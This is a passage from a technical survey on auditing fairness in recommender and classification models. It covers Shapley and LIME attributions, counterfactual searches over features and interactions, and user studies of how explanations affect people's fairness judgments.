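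Mougan and colleagues note that the SHAP software uses the interventional version by default. In their tests with linear models on four prediction tasks from US census data, the two versions gave nearly the same results on their fairness test. But on the job board, the choice of version changes gender's share of the gap from zero to half, so an auditor should always state which version produced the numbers.

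The weakness of the interventional version is that it mixes one person's features with another's, which can create people who could not exist, just as a flip test can create a man on maternity leave. If two features nearly always occur together, many of the combinations it feeds to the model will be unlike anything in the training data.

It also requires an auditor who can run the model on altered inputs. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) offers a method for outsiders such as Global Witness, who cannot do this. The method uses records of features and decisions to estimate each feature's "potential" contribution, measured as how far the feature and the decision contain the same information about the protected attribute. Career breaks could get some credit on a job board that used only gender, because both the break and the decision help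 to reveal who is a woman. An outsider can use such a result as a reason to demand access to the model, but not as proof that the model uses the feature.

### Thousands of inputs

A recommender has far more inputs than the job board. In a factorization machine, gender's share is still easy to find because it is the change that the gender embedding makes to an item's score. But every item in the catalogue has its own gap to divide.

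The rest of each gap is attributed to the columns that identify individual users. A share for "being user 7" doesn't show which of user 7's clicks mattered. To trace a gap back to behaviour, the auditor needs a model that takes each user's history as input, with one value for each film they might have watched.

The main obstacle is the number of feature subsets. Three features have 8 subsets and 20 have about a million. The 96 films watched by the average user in the smaller MovieLens dataset have about 8 × 10²⁸. Nobody can run a model that many times, so auditors use a sample of the subsets. Begley and colleagues did this, filling in the missing values from randomly chosen people in the data.

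When the auditor samples whole joining orders, the additions within each order still sum to the full gap. Too small a sample therefore gives individual features the wrong shares but leaves the total right. This is a serious problem when a thousand films divide a gap of 0.12, because the average share is only 0.00012, which can easily be smaller than the sampling error. The auditor can treat all the films of one genre as a single feature, which leaves about 20 features instead of thousands, but this hides positive and negative shares that cancel within a genre.

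### LIME and its instability

LIME is a popular, faster alternative to SHAP. To explain one recommendation, it creates many variants of the user, for example by deleting random films from their history, and gets the recommender's score for each. It then fits a linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to variants close to the real user. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Because LIME draws its variants at random, two runs can give different explanations of the same recommendation.

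Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation*, measured how often this happens with LIME-RS, a version of LIME for recommenders that samples real items according to their popularity. They used MovieLens 1M, a smaller MovieLens set with 610 users, and Yahoo! Movies. On each, they trained two recommenders that use film genres. Att-Item-kNN compares items by their genres and combines this with users' interactions, while VSM represents users and films in the same space of genres. They explained each user's top recommendation ten times with different random seeds and ranked the genres by weight.

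Constancy is the share of the ten runs that put the same genre, the most common one for that position, in a given position, averaged over users. The error rate is how often the top-ranked genre was not one of the film's genres.

| Recommender and dataset | Constancy, 1st genre | Constancy, 5th genre | Error rate, 1st genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Att-Item-kNN, MovieLens 1M | 0.91 | 0.57 | 28% |
| Att-Item-kNN, MovieLens Small | 0.88 | 0.56 | 24% |
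| Att-Item-kNN, Yahoo! Movies | 0.92 | 0.58 | 36% |
| VSM, MovieLens 1M | 0.89 | 0.78 | 54% |
| VSM, MovieLens Small | 0.95 | 0.80 | 44% |
| VSM, Yahoo! Movies | 0.97 | 0.91 | 10% |

The top genre was fairly stable, but for Att-Item-kNN the fifth-ranked genre changed in more than four runs out of ten. A stable top genre was not always accurate. With VSM on MovieLens 1M, the ten runs agreed on the top genre 89% of the time, but more than half of the top genres did not belong to the film. Some of these genres may reflect the user's general taste rather than the film. Anelli and colleagues suggest that sampling by popularity and limited genre data contribute to the errors.

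Both recommenders performed poorly. On MovieLens 1M, their nDCG scores were 0.023 and 0.017, compared with 0.085 for recommending the most popular films. LIME-RS might work better with a recommender that had learned more about its users.

The second study, *On the Bias-Variance Characteristics of LIME and SHAP* (Roberts, Elahi and Chandrashekar, 2022), tested whether explanations find the inputs that matter to the recommender. The recommender was a neural network that takes the list of films a user has watched and scores every other film. For 10,000 MovieLens users, the researchers explained the top recommendation with LIME and with SHAP, using 5,000 samples per method. They then deleted the films that the explanation ranked as most important, up to 30 in batches of six, and checked how far the recommended film dropped in the ranking. A larger drop meant that the explanation had better identified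 the important films.

SHAP did better than LIME overall, but the result depended on how many films the user had watched. When Roberts and colleagues sorted the users into eight equal groups by this number, SHAP was clearly better for those with the shortest histories, and LIME was better for those with the longest. To explain this, they drew 50 samples for each of 1,000 users and found that SHAP's estimates varied less from one sample to the next but were further off on average. For users with short histories, the lower variation more than made up for this.

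They attribute the difference to a constraint in SHAP, whose contributions must add up to the user's score minus the score of somebody with no history. LIME has no such constraint. They added it to LIME, and the resulting method, CLIMB, did about as well as SHAP for the 20 most important films and ran as fast as LIME.

The requirement that feature contributions add up to a person's score is even more important when dividing a gap between groups. LIME's weights need not add up to the score, so the differences in those weights between men and women need not add up to the gap. CLIMB's contributions do add up, but neither study divided a gap between groups or tested a sensitive attribute.

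Explanation errors that depend on the length of a user's history can also look like unfairness. Neophytou and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to be among the least active Last.fm listeners. If LIME is less accurate for these listeners, its explanations would be worse for women on average, even if the recommender used everyone's history in the same way. Averaging over thousands of users removes random noise, but not errors that are larger for one group.

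### Comparing the explanations instead of the outcomes

Since shares can cancel, Mougan and colleagues argue that an equal average outcome is too weak a standard. They propose equal treatment, which requires the Shapley values themselves to have the same distribution in each group. A score is the sum of its Shapley values plus a constant, so equal treatment also gives the groups the same distribution of scores. Groups can have the same distribution of scores without equal treatment, though. In one of their examples, a model adds two features, and one group is high on the first and low on the second while the other group is the opposite. The two groups have the same scores but different Shapley values for each feature.

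One test for equal treatment trains a classifier to predict each person's group from the Shapley values of their features, excluding the protected feature. The model being tested passes if the classifier does no better than chance, with an AUC near 0.5. In an experiment on 10,000 artificial people, one feature was correlated with the group but irrelevant to the prediction. A classifier trained on the raw inputs wrongly indicated unequal treatment, while the one trained on Shapley values correctly stayed near 0.5.

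They predicted income from United States census data and compared pairs of racial groups. Their classifier distinguished the groups better from the Shapley values than from the predictions alone. Education contributed a great deal to the difference, and hours worked contributed less. They call education a "highly discriminatory proxy", but it is also one of the more defensible reasons for predicting a higher income, and the test cannot show which description is right.

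On the job board, the best classifier of this kind reaches an AUC of 0.71. It would also reach 0.71 under the version with a bonus for women, so it detects a difference even though the average scores are equal. But the AUC would still be 0.71 if a career break lowered the score by only 0.002 and a search raised it by only 0.003, because the classifier's guesses depend on who has had a break or searched, not on how much either changes the score. If the board used only gender, the other features' Shapley values would all be zero and the AUC would be 0.5, the best possible result, even though the board would favour every man over every woman. The test is therefore a useful addition to the shares and the flip test, but a poor replacement for either.

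Equal treatment also fails whenever women search less than men, whatever the reason. Popoola and Sheppard's standard avoids this by comparing explanations only between people who are alike in the features relevant to the task, so two users with the same searches and breaks should get the same explanation regardless of gender. Someone has to decide which features are relevant, and path-specific fairness requires the same judgment.

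*Shapley meets Rawls* divides the gap in two stages. The first treats men and women as the contributors and finds each group's share of a measure of the model's performance. With two groups, the difference between their shares equals the difference between the groups' own results, so this stage restates the gap. The second stage divides each group's share among the features and, for each feature, subtracts one group's amount from the other's. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues provide a statistical test of whether each feature's difference could be due to chance.

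They applied it to the same census data as Begley and colleagues, using four features: age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. They measured the share of people earning over $50,000 whom the classifier correctly identified, divided by 0.5, the result of random guessing. The total difference of 0.48 in the table therefore means that the classifier found 24 percentage points more of the high-earning men than of the high-earning women. The table gives two ways of dividing this difference among the features. Features with positive numbers widen the gap in men's favour.

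| Feature | Shapley value | Equal Surplus value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 0.817 |
| Weekly hours | 0.281 | 0.218 |
| Years of education | 0.067 | −0.152 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −0.402 |
| Total | 0.482 | 0.481 |

Marital status narrows this gap, but it was a major source of the gap that Begley and colleagues divided. The two analyses used different models and outcomes. One compared average predictions for all men and women, and the other compared how well the model identified the men and women who had high incomes. Both results can therefore be correct, but saying that marital status "causes unfairness" in this dataset means little without specifying the gap.

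The Equal Surplus value is faster to compute than the Shapley value. It divides a total by giving each feature what it achieves alone and splitting the remainder equally. On the job board, gender, breaks and searches achieve 43.5, 7.5 and 11 points alone, and the remaining 3 points add 1 to each. The results, 44.5, 8.5 and 12, happen to equal the Shapley shares, but in the census data the two rules' shares for age differ by almost a factor of two. Equal Surplus can also credit a feature that the model doesn't use. If the board recorded eye colour and the model ignored it, eye colour would get 0.75 points of the gap.

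Amri-Jouidel and colleagues handle such disagreements by computing five rules of this family and accepting a feature as a source of unfairness if at least three show a significant difference. Age, hours and marital status meet this threshold, but years of education does not. The vote makes the result less dependent on the quirks of any one rule, but all five rules use the same model and data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate studies would be.

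The test took about 8 minutes for all five rules on a 56-core machine. The standard approach, which recomputes everything on 1,000 resampled datasets, took between 78 and 99 minutes per rule. The time saved was in the statistical test, and the experiment used only four features, which have 16 subsets, so it does not show that the full Shapley calculation would be feasible for a recommender. With thousands of inputs, an auditor could use Equal Surplus, which evaluates only each feature alone and all features together, or could search for a small change that closes the gap instead of dividing it.

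## Searching for the smallest change that closes the difference

An auditor can also look for a counterfactual explanation of a gap between groups, by asking which small change to the data would bring the gap down to a chosen level. The usual approach is to have a computer minimise

(gap)² + λ × (size of the change),

where λ sets how heavily a large change counts against a solution. Researchers have searched in this way for changes to feature values, to the attributes of users and items, and to past ratings.

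### The smallest change on the job board

Suppose 100 men and 100 women use the job board, with career breaks and searches in the usual proportions, and the engineering job reaches 95 of the men and 30 of the women. The auditor may alter any entry in anyone's record and wants to alter as few as possible. Each entry affects only one person, so closing the gap of 65 takes at least 65 alterations. The auditor could close it with exactly 65 by adding an engineering search to the records of 65 women who have none, by recording 42 women as men and adding a search for another 23 women, or by recording 45 men as women and adding a search for 20 women.

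These explanations are equally small, but they attribute the gap to different features. The one that adds 65 searches leaves out gender, although gender's Shapley share was 44.5 of the 65 points and the share of searches was only 12. A board relying on it might conclude that women should search more. Recording men as women closes most of the gap by hiding the job from men who used to see it.

Most methods also allow fractional changes, because a computer can then improve the change gradually, as it does when it trains a model. The 42 women with no break and no search score 0.40 and need another 0.06 to be shown the job. The table gives the smallest change to each column that would be enough. Each of these changes leaves a gap of 23 points.

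| Column | Change for each of the 42 women | Sum of the squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| Is a woman | From 1 to 0.4 | 15.1 |
| Has had a career break | From 0 to −0.3 | 3.8 |
| Has searched for engineering jobs | From 0 to 0.2 | 1.7 |

The search column needs the smallest change because it has the largest weight in the rule. A ranking by size of change therefore puts gender last, while the Shapley shares put it first. Taking the job away from the 45 men who score 0.50 would require an even smaller change. Each would have to lose just over 0.13 of a search, for a total penalty of only 0.8, and a gap of 20 points would remain. Penalizing the size of the change doesn't ensure that the change helps anyone.

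### Changing one feature at a time

Ge, Tan and colleagues (2022) introduced CEF (Counterfactual Explainable Fairness), a method for recommenders with many features, in *Explainable Fairness in Recommendation*. They used it to explain why popular items get more exposure than unpopular ones, so their experiments provide no direct evidence about men and women.

CEF takes its features from reviews. A language tool extracts each feature that a reviewer mentions and whether the comment is positive or negative. From a review that praises a sweater's colour and complains about its sleeves, it records "colour, positive" and "sleeve, negative". Ge and colleagues collect these records in two tables. The user table holds how much each user cares about each feature. The entry is 0 if the user has never mentioned the feature, and otherwise

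A = 1 + 4 × (2/(1 + e^(−t)) − 1),

where t is the number of mentions. One mention gives 2.8, three give 4.6, and the value never exceeds 5, the top of the rating scale. The item table holds how well each item does on each feature. The entry is 0 if nobody has mentioned the feature, and otherwise

B = 1 + 4/(1 + e^(−t·s)),

where s is the average sentiment, from −1 to +1. Three complaints about a sweater's sleeves give 1.2, and three compliments give 4.8.

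A neural network takes a user's row and an item's row, combines them, and produces a score. After training the network, Ge and colleagues freeze it. They call the fifth of items with the most interactions popular. Demographic parity between items then requires popular items to fill a fifth of the places in users' top-five lists, and the gap is

Ψ = (places held by popular items) − ¼ × (places held by other items).

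CEF takes one feature at a time and looks for a set of numbers Δ, one for every user and one for every item, to add to that feature's column in the two tables. On data from the review site Yelp, with 12,028 users and 20,181 businesses, this means 32,209 numbers for each feature. The computer adjusts them to minimise

Ψ² + λ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A count of places jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives the computer no direction to follow, so CEF replaces the count with the scores of the recommended items.

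Each feature then gets a score equal to the fall in the gap minus β times the sum of the squared changes. The features with the highest scores are the explanation. CEF runs one search for each of Yelp's 106 features, whereas computing exact Shapley values would require evaluating about 8 × 10³¹ subsets of features.

Ge and colleagues use the penalty to protect accuracy. The network learned to recommend from the original tables, so its recommendations are likely to get worse as the values move further from them. The size of the change is a reasonable but indirect measure of lost accuracy, because a small change to an important feature can reduce accuracy more than a large change to a trivial one.

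### The erasure test

To check a ranking of features, Ge and colleagues set the top 5, 10 or 20 features to zero in both tables, for every user and item, and run the frozen network again. They want this to give less popular items more places with little loss of accuracy. Researchers who explain individual predictions, by contrast, usually count a large loss of accuracy as a success, because it shows that the model relied on the erased features.

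For each user, the network ranked five hidden items (the last ones the user had reviewed) and 100 random ones. Since there are five hidden items and five places, F1 is the share of the top five places that hold a hidden item. Random guessing would give about 4.8%. The table shows the results with 20 features erased.

| Features erased | Yelp: less popular items | Yelp: F1 | Electronics: less popular items | Electronics: F1 |
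|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 16.1% | 5.2% | 15.1% |
| 20 at random | 5.2% | 14.8% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| 20 commonest among items | 6.4% | 14.9% | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| 20 with the highest sampled Shapley values | 8.3% | 14.8% | 5.0% | 15.1% |
| 20 chosen by CEF | 10.2% | 15.3% | 10.3% | 13.2% |

(The table of starting values in the paper appears to have swapped F1 and nDCG for Yelp. The 16.1% here is the value that fits the paper's text.)

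On Yelp, CEF did better than the Shapley values on both measures. The comparison is somewhat biased toward CEF, because Ge and colleagues estimated each Shapley value from only 100 random sets of features, and because Shapley values divide the gap without regard to accuracy.

On Electronics, a set of Amazon reviews, CEF doubled the share of less popular items, but accuracy fell by about an eighth. Erasing the five most common item features had almost the same effect, giving a 9.7% share of less popular items and an F1 of 13.1%. CEF's advantage came earlier, with ten features erased, when it raised the share to 7.2% while F1 fell only to 14.9%. No other method raised the share as much with so small a loss of accuracy. On a third dataset, of CDs and vinyl records, erasing CEF's 20 features raised the share only from 7.0% to 7.4%, while erasing 20 random features raised it to 7.6%.

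All these gains are small compared with the goal. Less popular items make up 80% of the catalogue, so demographic parity would give them 80% of the places.

The erasure test sets features to zero instead of applying the change the search found, so it tests the ranking of the features and not the change itself. Erasing features can also improve the result simply by removing information. Popular items have more reviews, and so more filled cells in the table, than other items, and Ge and colleagues point out that erasing any feature tends to narrow this difference. On Electronics, erasing common features produced a large gain, but the recommender lost a third of its accuracy.

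The same weakness would matter when comparing men and women. A gap in recommendation quality between them shrinks if the recommendations become useless to everyone, so an auditor should compare features only at similar levels of accuracy.

CEF's top five features on Yelp were "meal", "cheese", "dish", "chicken" and "taste". The top five by Shapley value were "server", "size", "pizza", "food" and "restaurant". It is hard to see how an operator would act on a feature such as "cheese". Ge and colleagues say their framework works with other definitions of fairness, and an auditor could replace Ψ with the difference between men's and women's chances of seeing a job. The features would then be topics that people mention, so the output would probably be a list of candidate proxies for gender. Ge and colleagues did not test this.

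### Searching over whole attributes

A fractional change makes some sense for a feature such as how much a user cares about sleeves, but not for recorded gender. *Counterfactual Explanation for Fairness in Recommendation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives "gender=0.19" as an example of a value that explains nothing. Its method, CFairER, searches over whole attributes instead.

In an invented example, applying the attributes "Female", "U.S." and "Discount" together would reduce the disparity from 0.90 to 0.19, and applying "Female" alone would reduce it just as much. The smaller set is the better explanation because the other two attributes don't reduce the disparity any further.

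CFairER stores users, items and their attributes in one graph that links, for example, a film to its director. A neural network turns each user, item and attribute into an embedding. A separate matrix factorization model makes the recommendations. The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards.

1. The program receives a user and that user's current list of recommendations.
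2. An attention score, which estimates how relevant each attribute is, cuts the candidates to a few dozen.
3. The program picks one attribute, and CFairER multiplies the embedding of the user (or of the recommended items) by the attribute's embedding, position by position.
4. The recommender makes a new list, and CFairER calculates the new disparity.
5. The program receives its reward.

The reward is

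r = cos(U, U′) + cos(V, V′), plus 1 if the disparity fell by at least ε.

U and U′ are the user's embedding before and after the change, V and V′ are the items' embeddings, and cos is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The reward is therefore highest when the program reduces the disparity while changing the embeddings little. The program learns from a log of randomly chosen attributes, with a correction for the difference between the random choices and its own.

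Wang and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as minimal, but the reward measures how far the embeddings move. It doesn't account for how many attributes the program used or test whether fewer would have worked. Multiplying a woman's embedding by the one for "Female" also doesn't show how the system would have treated her as a man, so an explanation that included gender would not be equivalent to a flip test.

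The experiments again compared popular items with less popular ones. Gender motivates the method and appears in the invented example, but the datasets that Wang and colleagues describe contain features such as business categories, film directors and artist tags. The data from the music service Last.fm has 1,892 user attributes, the same as the number of users, so these attributes are presumably links to friends.

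Wang and colleagues used the erasure test on lists of 40. They combined all the attributes with the embeddings, then removed those each method had picked. They reported results with 20 attributes erased.

| Dataset | Method | nDCG@40 | Popular items in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Random | 0.012 | 18.7% |
| Yelp | CEF | 0.023 | 14.2% |
| Yelp | CFairER | 0.029 | 13.0% |
| Douban (films) | Random | 0.035 | 16.9% |
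| Douban (films) | CEF | 0.081 | 9.5% |
| Douban (films) | CFairER | 0.090 | 11.0% |
| Last.fm | Random | 0.059 | 76.9% |
| Last.fm | CEF | 0.100 | 56.0% |
| Last.fm | CFairER | 0.119 | 57.4% |

CFairER was the most accurate on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues write that it was also the fairest on all three, but CEF recommended fewer popular items on Douban and Last.fm. CFairER did have the lowest Gini coefficient, their other measure of fairness, on every dataset (0.20 against CEF's 0.31 on Yelp). A lower coefficient means more equal exposure.

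A lower share of popular items is always scored as better. Popular items are again the top fifth, so parity would give them 20% of the places. On Yelp and Douban every method was below that, and random erasure came closest to it. By the paper's own definition of demographic parity, the methods with the best scores on those two datasets gave popular items too little exposure. A lower share clearly meant a smaller gap only on Last.fm.

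### Deleting ratings

Some methods study groups of users by deleting past interactions instead of changing features. A recommender with no gender column still depends on what men and women have watched or bought, so deleting some of those records and running the recommender again shows which ones affect the gap between the groups.

Zafeiriou, Tsaparas and Pitoura did this in *Counterfactual Explanations for Recommendation Bias* with a recommender based on random walks. A network links each user to every film they have rated. A walker starts at a user, follows links at random, and at each step jumps back to the start with probability γ. A film's score for the user is the share of time the walker spends at that film in the long run.

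The researchers measured bias with a ratio, for example the average score of romance films for men divided by the average score of action films for men. An explanation is the smallest set of ratings whose deletion brings the ratio up to a target, usually 1. Running the walk again for each possible deletion would take too long, so they derived a formula for the effect of one. If user x's rating of film y disappears, user u's score for film i changes by

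p_u(x) × c(m_i − p_y(i)) / (n − 1 − c(m_x − p_y(x))), with c = (1 − γ)/γ.

Here p_a(b) is the share of time that a walk from a spends at b, n is the number of films that x has rated, and m_i and m_x are the averages of p_j(i) and p_j(x) over those films j. The numerator is positive when a walk from film y spends a smaller share of its time at film i than walks from x's films do on average. For a typical user with many ratings, n dominates the denominator, so deleting one rating has little effect. The best ratings to delete therefore tend to belong to people who have rated few films.

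Zafeiriou and colleagues applied the method to the 448 action and romance films in MovieLens 100K, with 670 men and 273 women. Men's average score for romance was 0.70 times their average score for action. Three searches brought the ratio to 1.

| What the search selects | Result |
|---|---|
| Single ratings | Fewest deletions, spread over 320 men and 148 films |
| Men, deleting all their ratings of action films | 44 men |
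| Action films, deleting all men's ratings of them | 22 films |

The search for single ratings chose men with few ratings, while the search for whole users chose men who had rated many action films. The two selections had no men in common, so an auditor who asks which men are responsible for the gap gets a different correct answer from each search. The selection of films is easier to interpret. It begins with *Air Force One*, *The Godfather*, *The Princess Bride*, *Independence Day* and *Star Trek: First Contact*, and 16 of the 22 films are among the hundred most popular.

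The ratio of 0.70 compares two kinds of film for the same men, so it may simply reflect their taste. In a second test, which compared men with women, men's average score for romance films was 0.92 times women's. Deleting single ratings again closed the gap with the fewest deletions. Deleting ratings of 22 films also closed it, but deleting all the action ratings of selected men was much less effective. Heavy users are connected to many others, so removing their action ratings raised women's romance scores as well as men's.

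The gap in these tests is a difference in average scores, not in the recommendation lists or how well they suit people. Zafeiriou and colleagues did not measure how the deletions affected accuracy. They did show that explanations for single users can be short. For a user whose romance scores averaged about 0.7 of their action scores, deleting 12 ratings or fewer was enough.

### Closing a gap in quality between men and women

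In *GNNUERS*, Medda, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) studied whether men and women get equally good recommendations, measured by nDCG@10. Their method works on graph neural networks, which build a user's embedding partly from the embeddings of the items the user has interacted with. Those item embeddings depend in turn on everyone else who has interacted with the items, so deleting one interaction can affect many people.

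GNNUERS attaches an adjustable number to every interaction and deletes the interaction if the number falls below a threshold. With the recommender's weights frozen, the search minimises the squared difference in recommendation quality between the groups, plus a penalty that grows with the number of deletions. Medda and colleagues gave the search access to the hidden interactions on which they measured the gap, because they wanted to explain that gap, not repair the system.

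They define an ideal explanation as one that closes the gap completely, deletes as few interactions as possible and leaves overall quality about the same. They do not claim that one always exists. Their search works against the quality condition because its updates use only the better-served group's results, which favors deletions that make that group's recommendations worse.

The experiments covered three recommenders and four datasets. The table shows how the deletions changed nDCG for men and women on MovieLens 1M, where men got better recommendations, and on a Last.fm dataset of 268 listeners, where women did.

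| Recommender | MovieLens: men | MovieLens: women | Last.fm: men | Last.fm: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCMC | −24.2% | −14.6% | −12.0% | −26.4% |
| LightGCN | −22.8% | −17.6% | −7.9% | −16.7% |
| NGCF | −7.8% | −1.8% | −0.9% | −12.4% |

The gap between men and women narrowed significantly in all six cases. Deleting interactions at random did not narrow it, except with GCMC on Last.fm, so the search had found interactions that contributed to the gap. But the gap narrowed because the better-served group lost more recommendation quality than the other group. Medda and colleagues call the worse-served group's loss negligible. That is fair for NGCF, but with the other two recommenders, women on MovieLens lost 15% to 18% of their recommendation quality. On a grocery dataset, GCMC's recommendation quality fell by 67% for younger shoppers and 79% for older ones. Across all the experiments, including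 a version that could delete only the better-served group's interactions, no group's quality rose by more than 2.5%.

The job board shows why deletion tends to work this way. If an auditor could only delete engineering searches, the best option would be to delete the searches of the 5 men in 100 who have both searched and had a career break. Their scores would fall from 0.60 to 0.30 and they would miss the job. The gap would shrink from 65 points to 60 without any woman gaining.

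The deletions are still useful as a diagnosis, but they need interpretation, because even 1% of the MovieLens training data, which was enough in some of the tests with age groups, is about 7,000 ratings. Medda and colleagues therefore summarised the users whose interactions the search had deleted. On MovieLens, with NGCF, most of the deleted ratings belonged to men, especially men who had rated few films and shared few with other men. On Last.fm, most of the deleted interactions belonged to women who had listened to few artists and men who had listened to many. The researchers offer these patterns as conjectures about the cause. The conjectures concern how active and well connected users are, which fits Neophytou and colleagues' finding that activity was the best predictor of recommendation quality.

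The search took about 1 to 45 minutes on one powerful graphics processor, and less on a tiny insurance dataset. An auditor has to run it only once for each sensitive attribute. It needs full access to the recommender because it calculates how the output responds to tiny changes in each number. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a search that needs only the recommender's observable responses. Its "groups" are people who receive a recommendation together, such as a family choosing a film, so its results don't carry over directly to gaps between men and women.

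### Adding interactions instead

Much of the same team then reversed the search. In *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) added interactions only for the worse-served group, to close the gap by improving that group's recommendations. On the job board, this corresponds to adding engineering searches to women's records.

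The results varied by model and dataset. On MovieLens 1M, the basic version closed the gender gap completely for LightGCN but widened it by 14.5% for GCMC and 6.9% for NGCF. The researchers then limited the additions to women whose ten recommendations had included nothing relevant, and to films women tend to prefer. This closed the gap for NGCF and cut it by 54% for GCMC. On Last.fm, the basic version more than doubled the gender gap for LightGCN. Boratto and colleagues take such differences as a sign that some of the unfairness comes from the model rather than the data.

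Those figures come from the interactions that the search used. On separate MovieLens test data, NGCF still had a gender gap of 0.017, with an average nDCG of 0.130. The added interactions had closed the gap on the women's choices used in the search but not on those in the test data. An auditor who finds a small change that closes a gap should therefore check it on interactions that the search has not seen.

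## What people make of an explanation that names gender or age

An auditor who computes an explanation can check it against the model, but most other people see only the explanation, such as a chart beside a recommendation or a line under an advertisement giving the reason it appeared. Experiments have given little support to the idea that people who see a model relying on gender will notice the bias and correct for it, though companies and researchers often defend explanations on those grounds.

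### Loan decisions with a model biased on purpose

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 crowd-workers in the United States to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applicants came from the records of the lending site Prosper, which omit gender because US lenders may not consider it. The researchers therefore assigned each applicant a gender so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. In a second version, they replaced gender with a university, either a women's college or a co-educational college of similar rank. They then trained a model that adds up weighted features, as the job board's rule does. It learned to give lower scores to women in the first version and to applicants from women's colleges in the second.

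Each participant judged ten applicants, five women and five men, and saw the model's prediction for each one. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, so the women's acceptance rate was 0.67 times the men's. Some participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction.

After the first ten applicants, every participant read a notice that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% threshold that US guidelines use for evidence of discrimination. Some of those who saw universities also received a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women. The others got only a general remark that models can discriminate through proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

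The table shows how the charts and notices changed two results. One is participants' agreement, on a scale of 1 to 5, that the model was fair across genders. The other is the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates in participants' own decisions, where 1 means equal rates. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| Comparison | Feature shown | Change in fairness rating | Change in acceptance ratio |
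|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, against no charts | Gender | −0.89* | −0.13* |
| Charts, against no charts | University | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Charts and bias notice, against charts alone | Gender | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Charts and both notices, against charts alone | University | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Charts and bias notice, against neither | Gender | −1.01* | +0.01 |
| Charts and both notices, against neither | University | −0.46* | +0.03 |

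People who saw gender in the charts rated the model as much less fair, but they also followed it more closely. They accepted 13 percentage points fewer women than people who saw no charts, while the change for men could have been due to chance. People who saw universities in the charts did not rate the model as less fair, but they accepted 7 points fewer women.

The participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Without charts, they relied on their own impressions of the colleges, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With charts, one participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", though the researchers had chosen colleges of similar rank. The chart gave the participant a respectable-sounding reason for the prediction. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a model's unfair predictions instead of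 challenging them.

The charts also made decisions more accurate, by 4 points with gender and 2 points with universities. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, and anyone who accepted fewer women was likely to score higher.

For people who had the charts, the notices mostly undid the harm the charts had caused. Those who learned about both the bias and the link between universities and gender became more aware of the unfairness and accepted 10 points more women than in their first ten decisions, while their accuracy fell by about 2 points. But the charts had already made those first decisions less fair. This group's acceptance ratio was only 0.03 higher than that of people who had neither charts nor notices, a difference that could easily be chance.

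Notices without charts did not reliably bring women's and men's acceptance rates closer together, even when people learned about the link and rated the model less fair. Those people did accept more of the applicants who were likely to repay late, and their accuracy fell by about 2 points. Goyal and colleagues think these participants knew the model was biased but could not tell which predictions to overturn. One participant who had read only the general remark about proxies suspected Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to recognise a biased prediction. Another wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

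Every group read a notice before judging the second ten applicants, so part of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the notices. In every condition, the participants' decisions were more equal than the model's predictions. People corrected some of the bias without any explanation, but they corrected less of it when they saw the charts.

Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin on bids for rental housing. Explanations made people's decisions less fair there too, and the effect lasted after the researchers removed both the predictions and the explanations.

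### Telling professors from teachers

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, kept the recommendations the same and varied only the explanation. Each of the 600 participants read 14 short online biographies and decided whether the subject of each was a professor or a teacher. They saw a model's recommendation for each biography and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

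The researchers trained one model on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd", and another on words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". They picked biographies on which the two models agreed. One group of participants saw the job words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no highlights. Eight of the 14 recommendations were correct. All six errors followed stereotypes, with three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors.

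The highlights did not improve accuracy. Participants were right 59% of the time with no highlights, 57% with job words highlighted and 58% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences could be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57% of the time.

The highlighted words affected how fair people thought the model was. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw gendered words highlighted rated the fairness of the model's procedures 2.54 on average, compared with 3.53 for people who saw job words. People with the lowest opinion of the model's fairness overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those with the highest overrode 31%. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than people who saw job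 words. But a lower opinion of the model did not help people find its errors, since overrides of correct and incorrect recommendations increased at about the same rate.

The extra overrides still changed whom participants misclassified. With no highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 points to 9.7, which made decisions fairer by the standard of equal error rates. Participants mistook fewer women professors for teachers, but they also mistook more men professors for teachers. Highlighting job words widened the gap.

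The result for the group that saw job words is more worrying for an auditor. Every highlighted word was relevant to telling professors from teachers, and this group rated the model as fairer than the group that saw gendered words did, although all the model's errors in the test followed stereotypes. An operator could therefore get users to accept a biased system by showing them only features that look legitimate. Dimanov and colleagues showed that it is possible to tamper with an explanation, but the operator would not have to do so if the model already worked through proxies.

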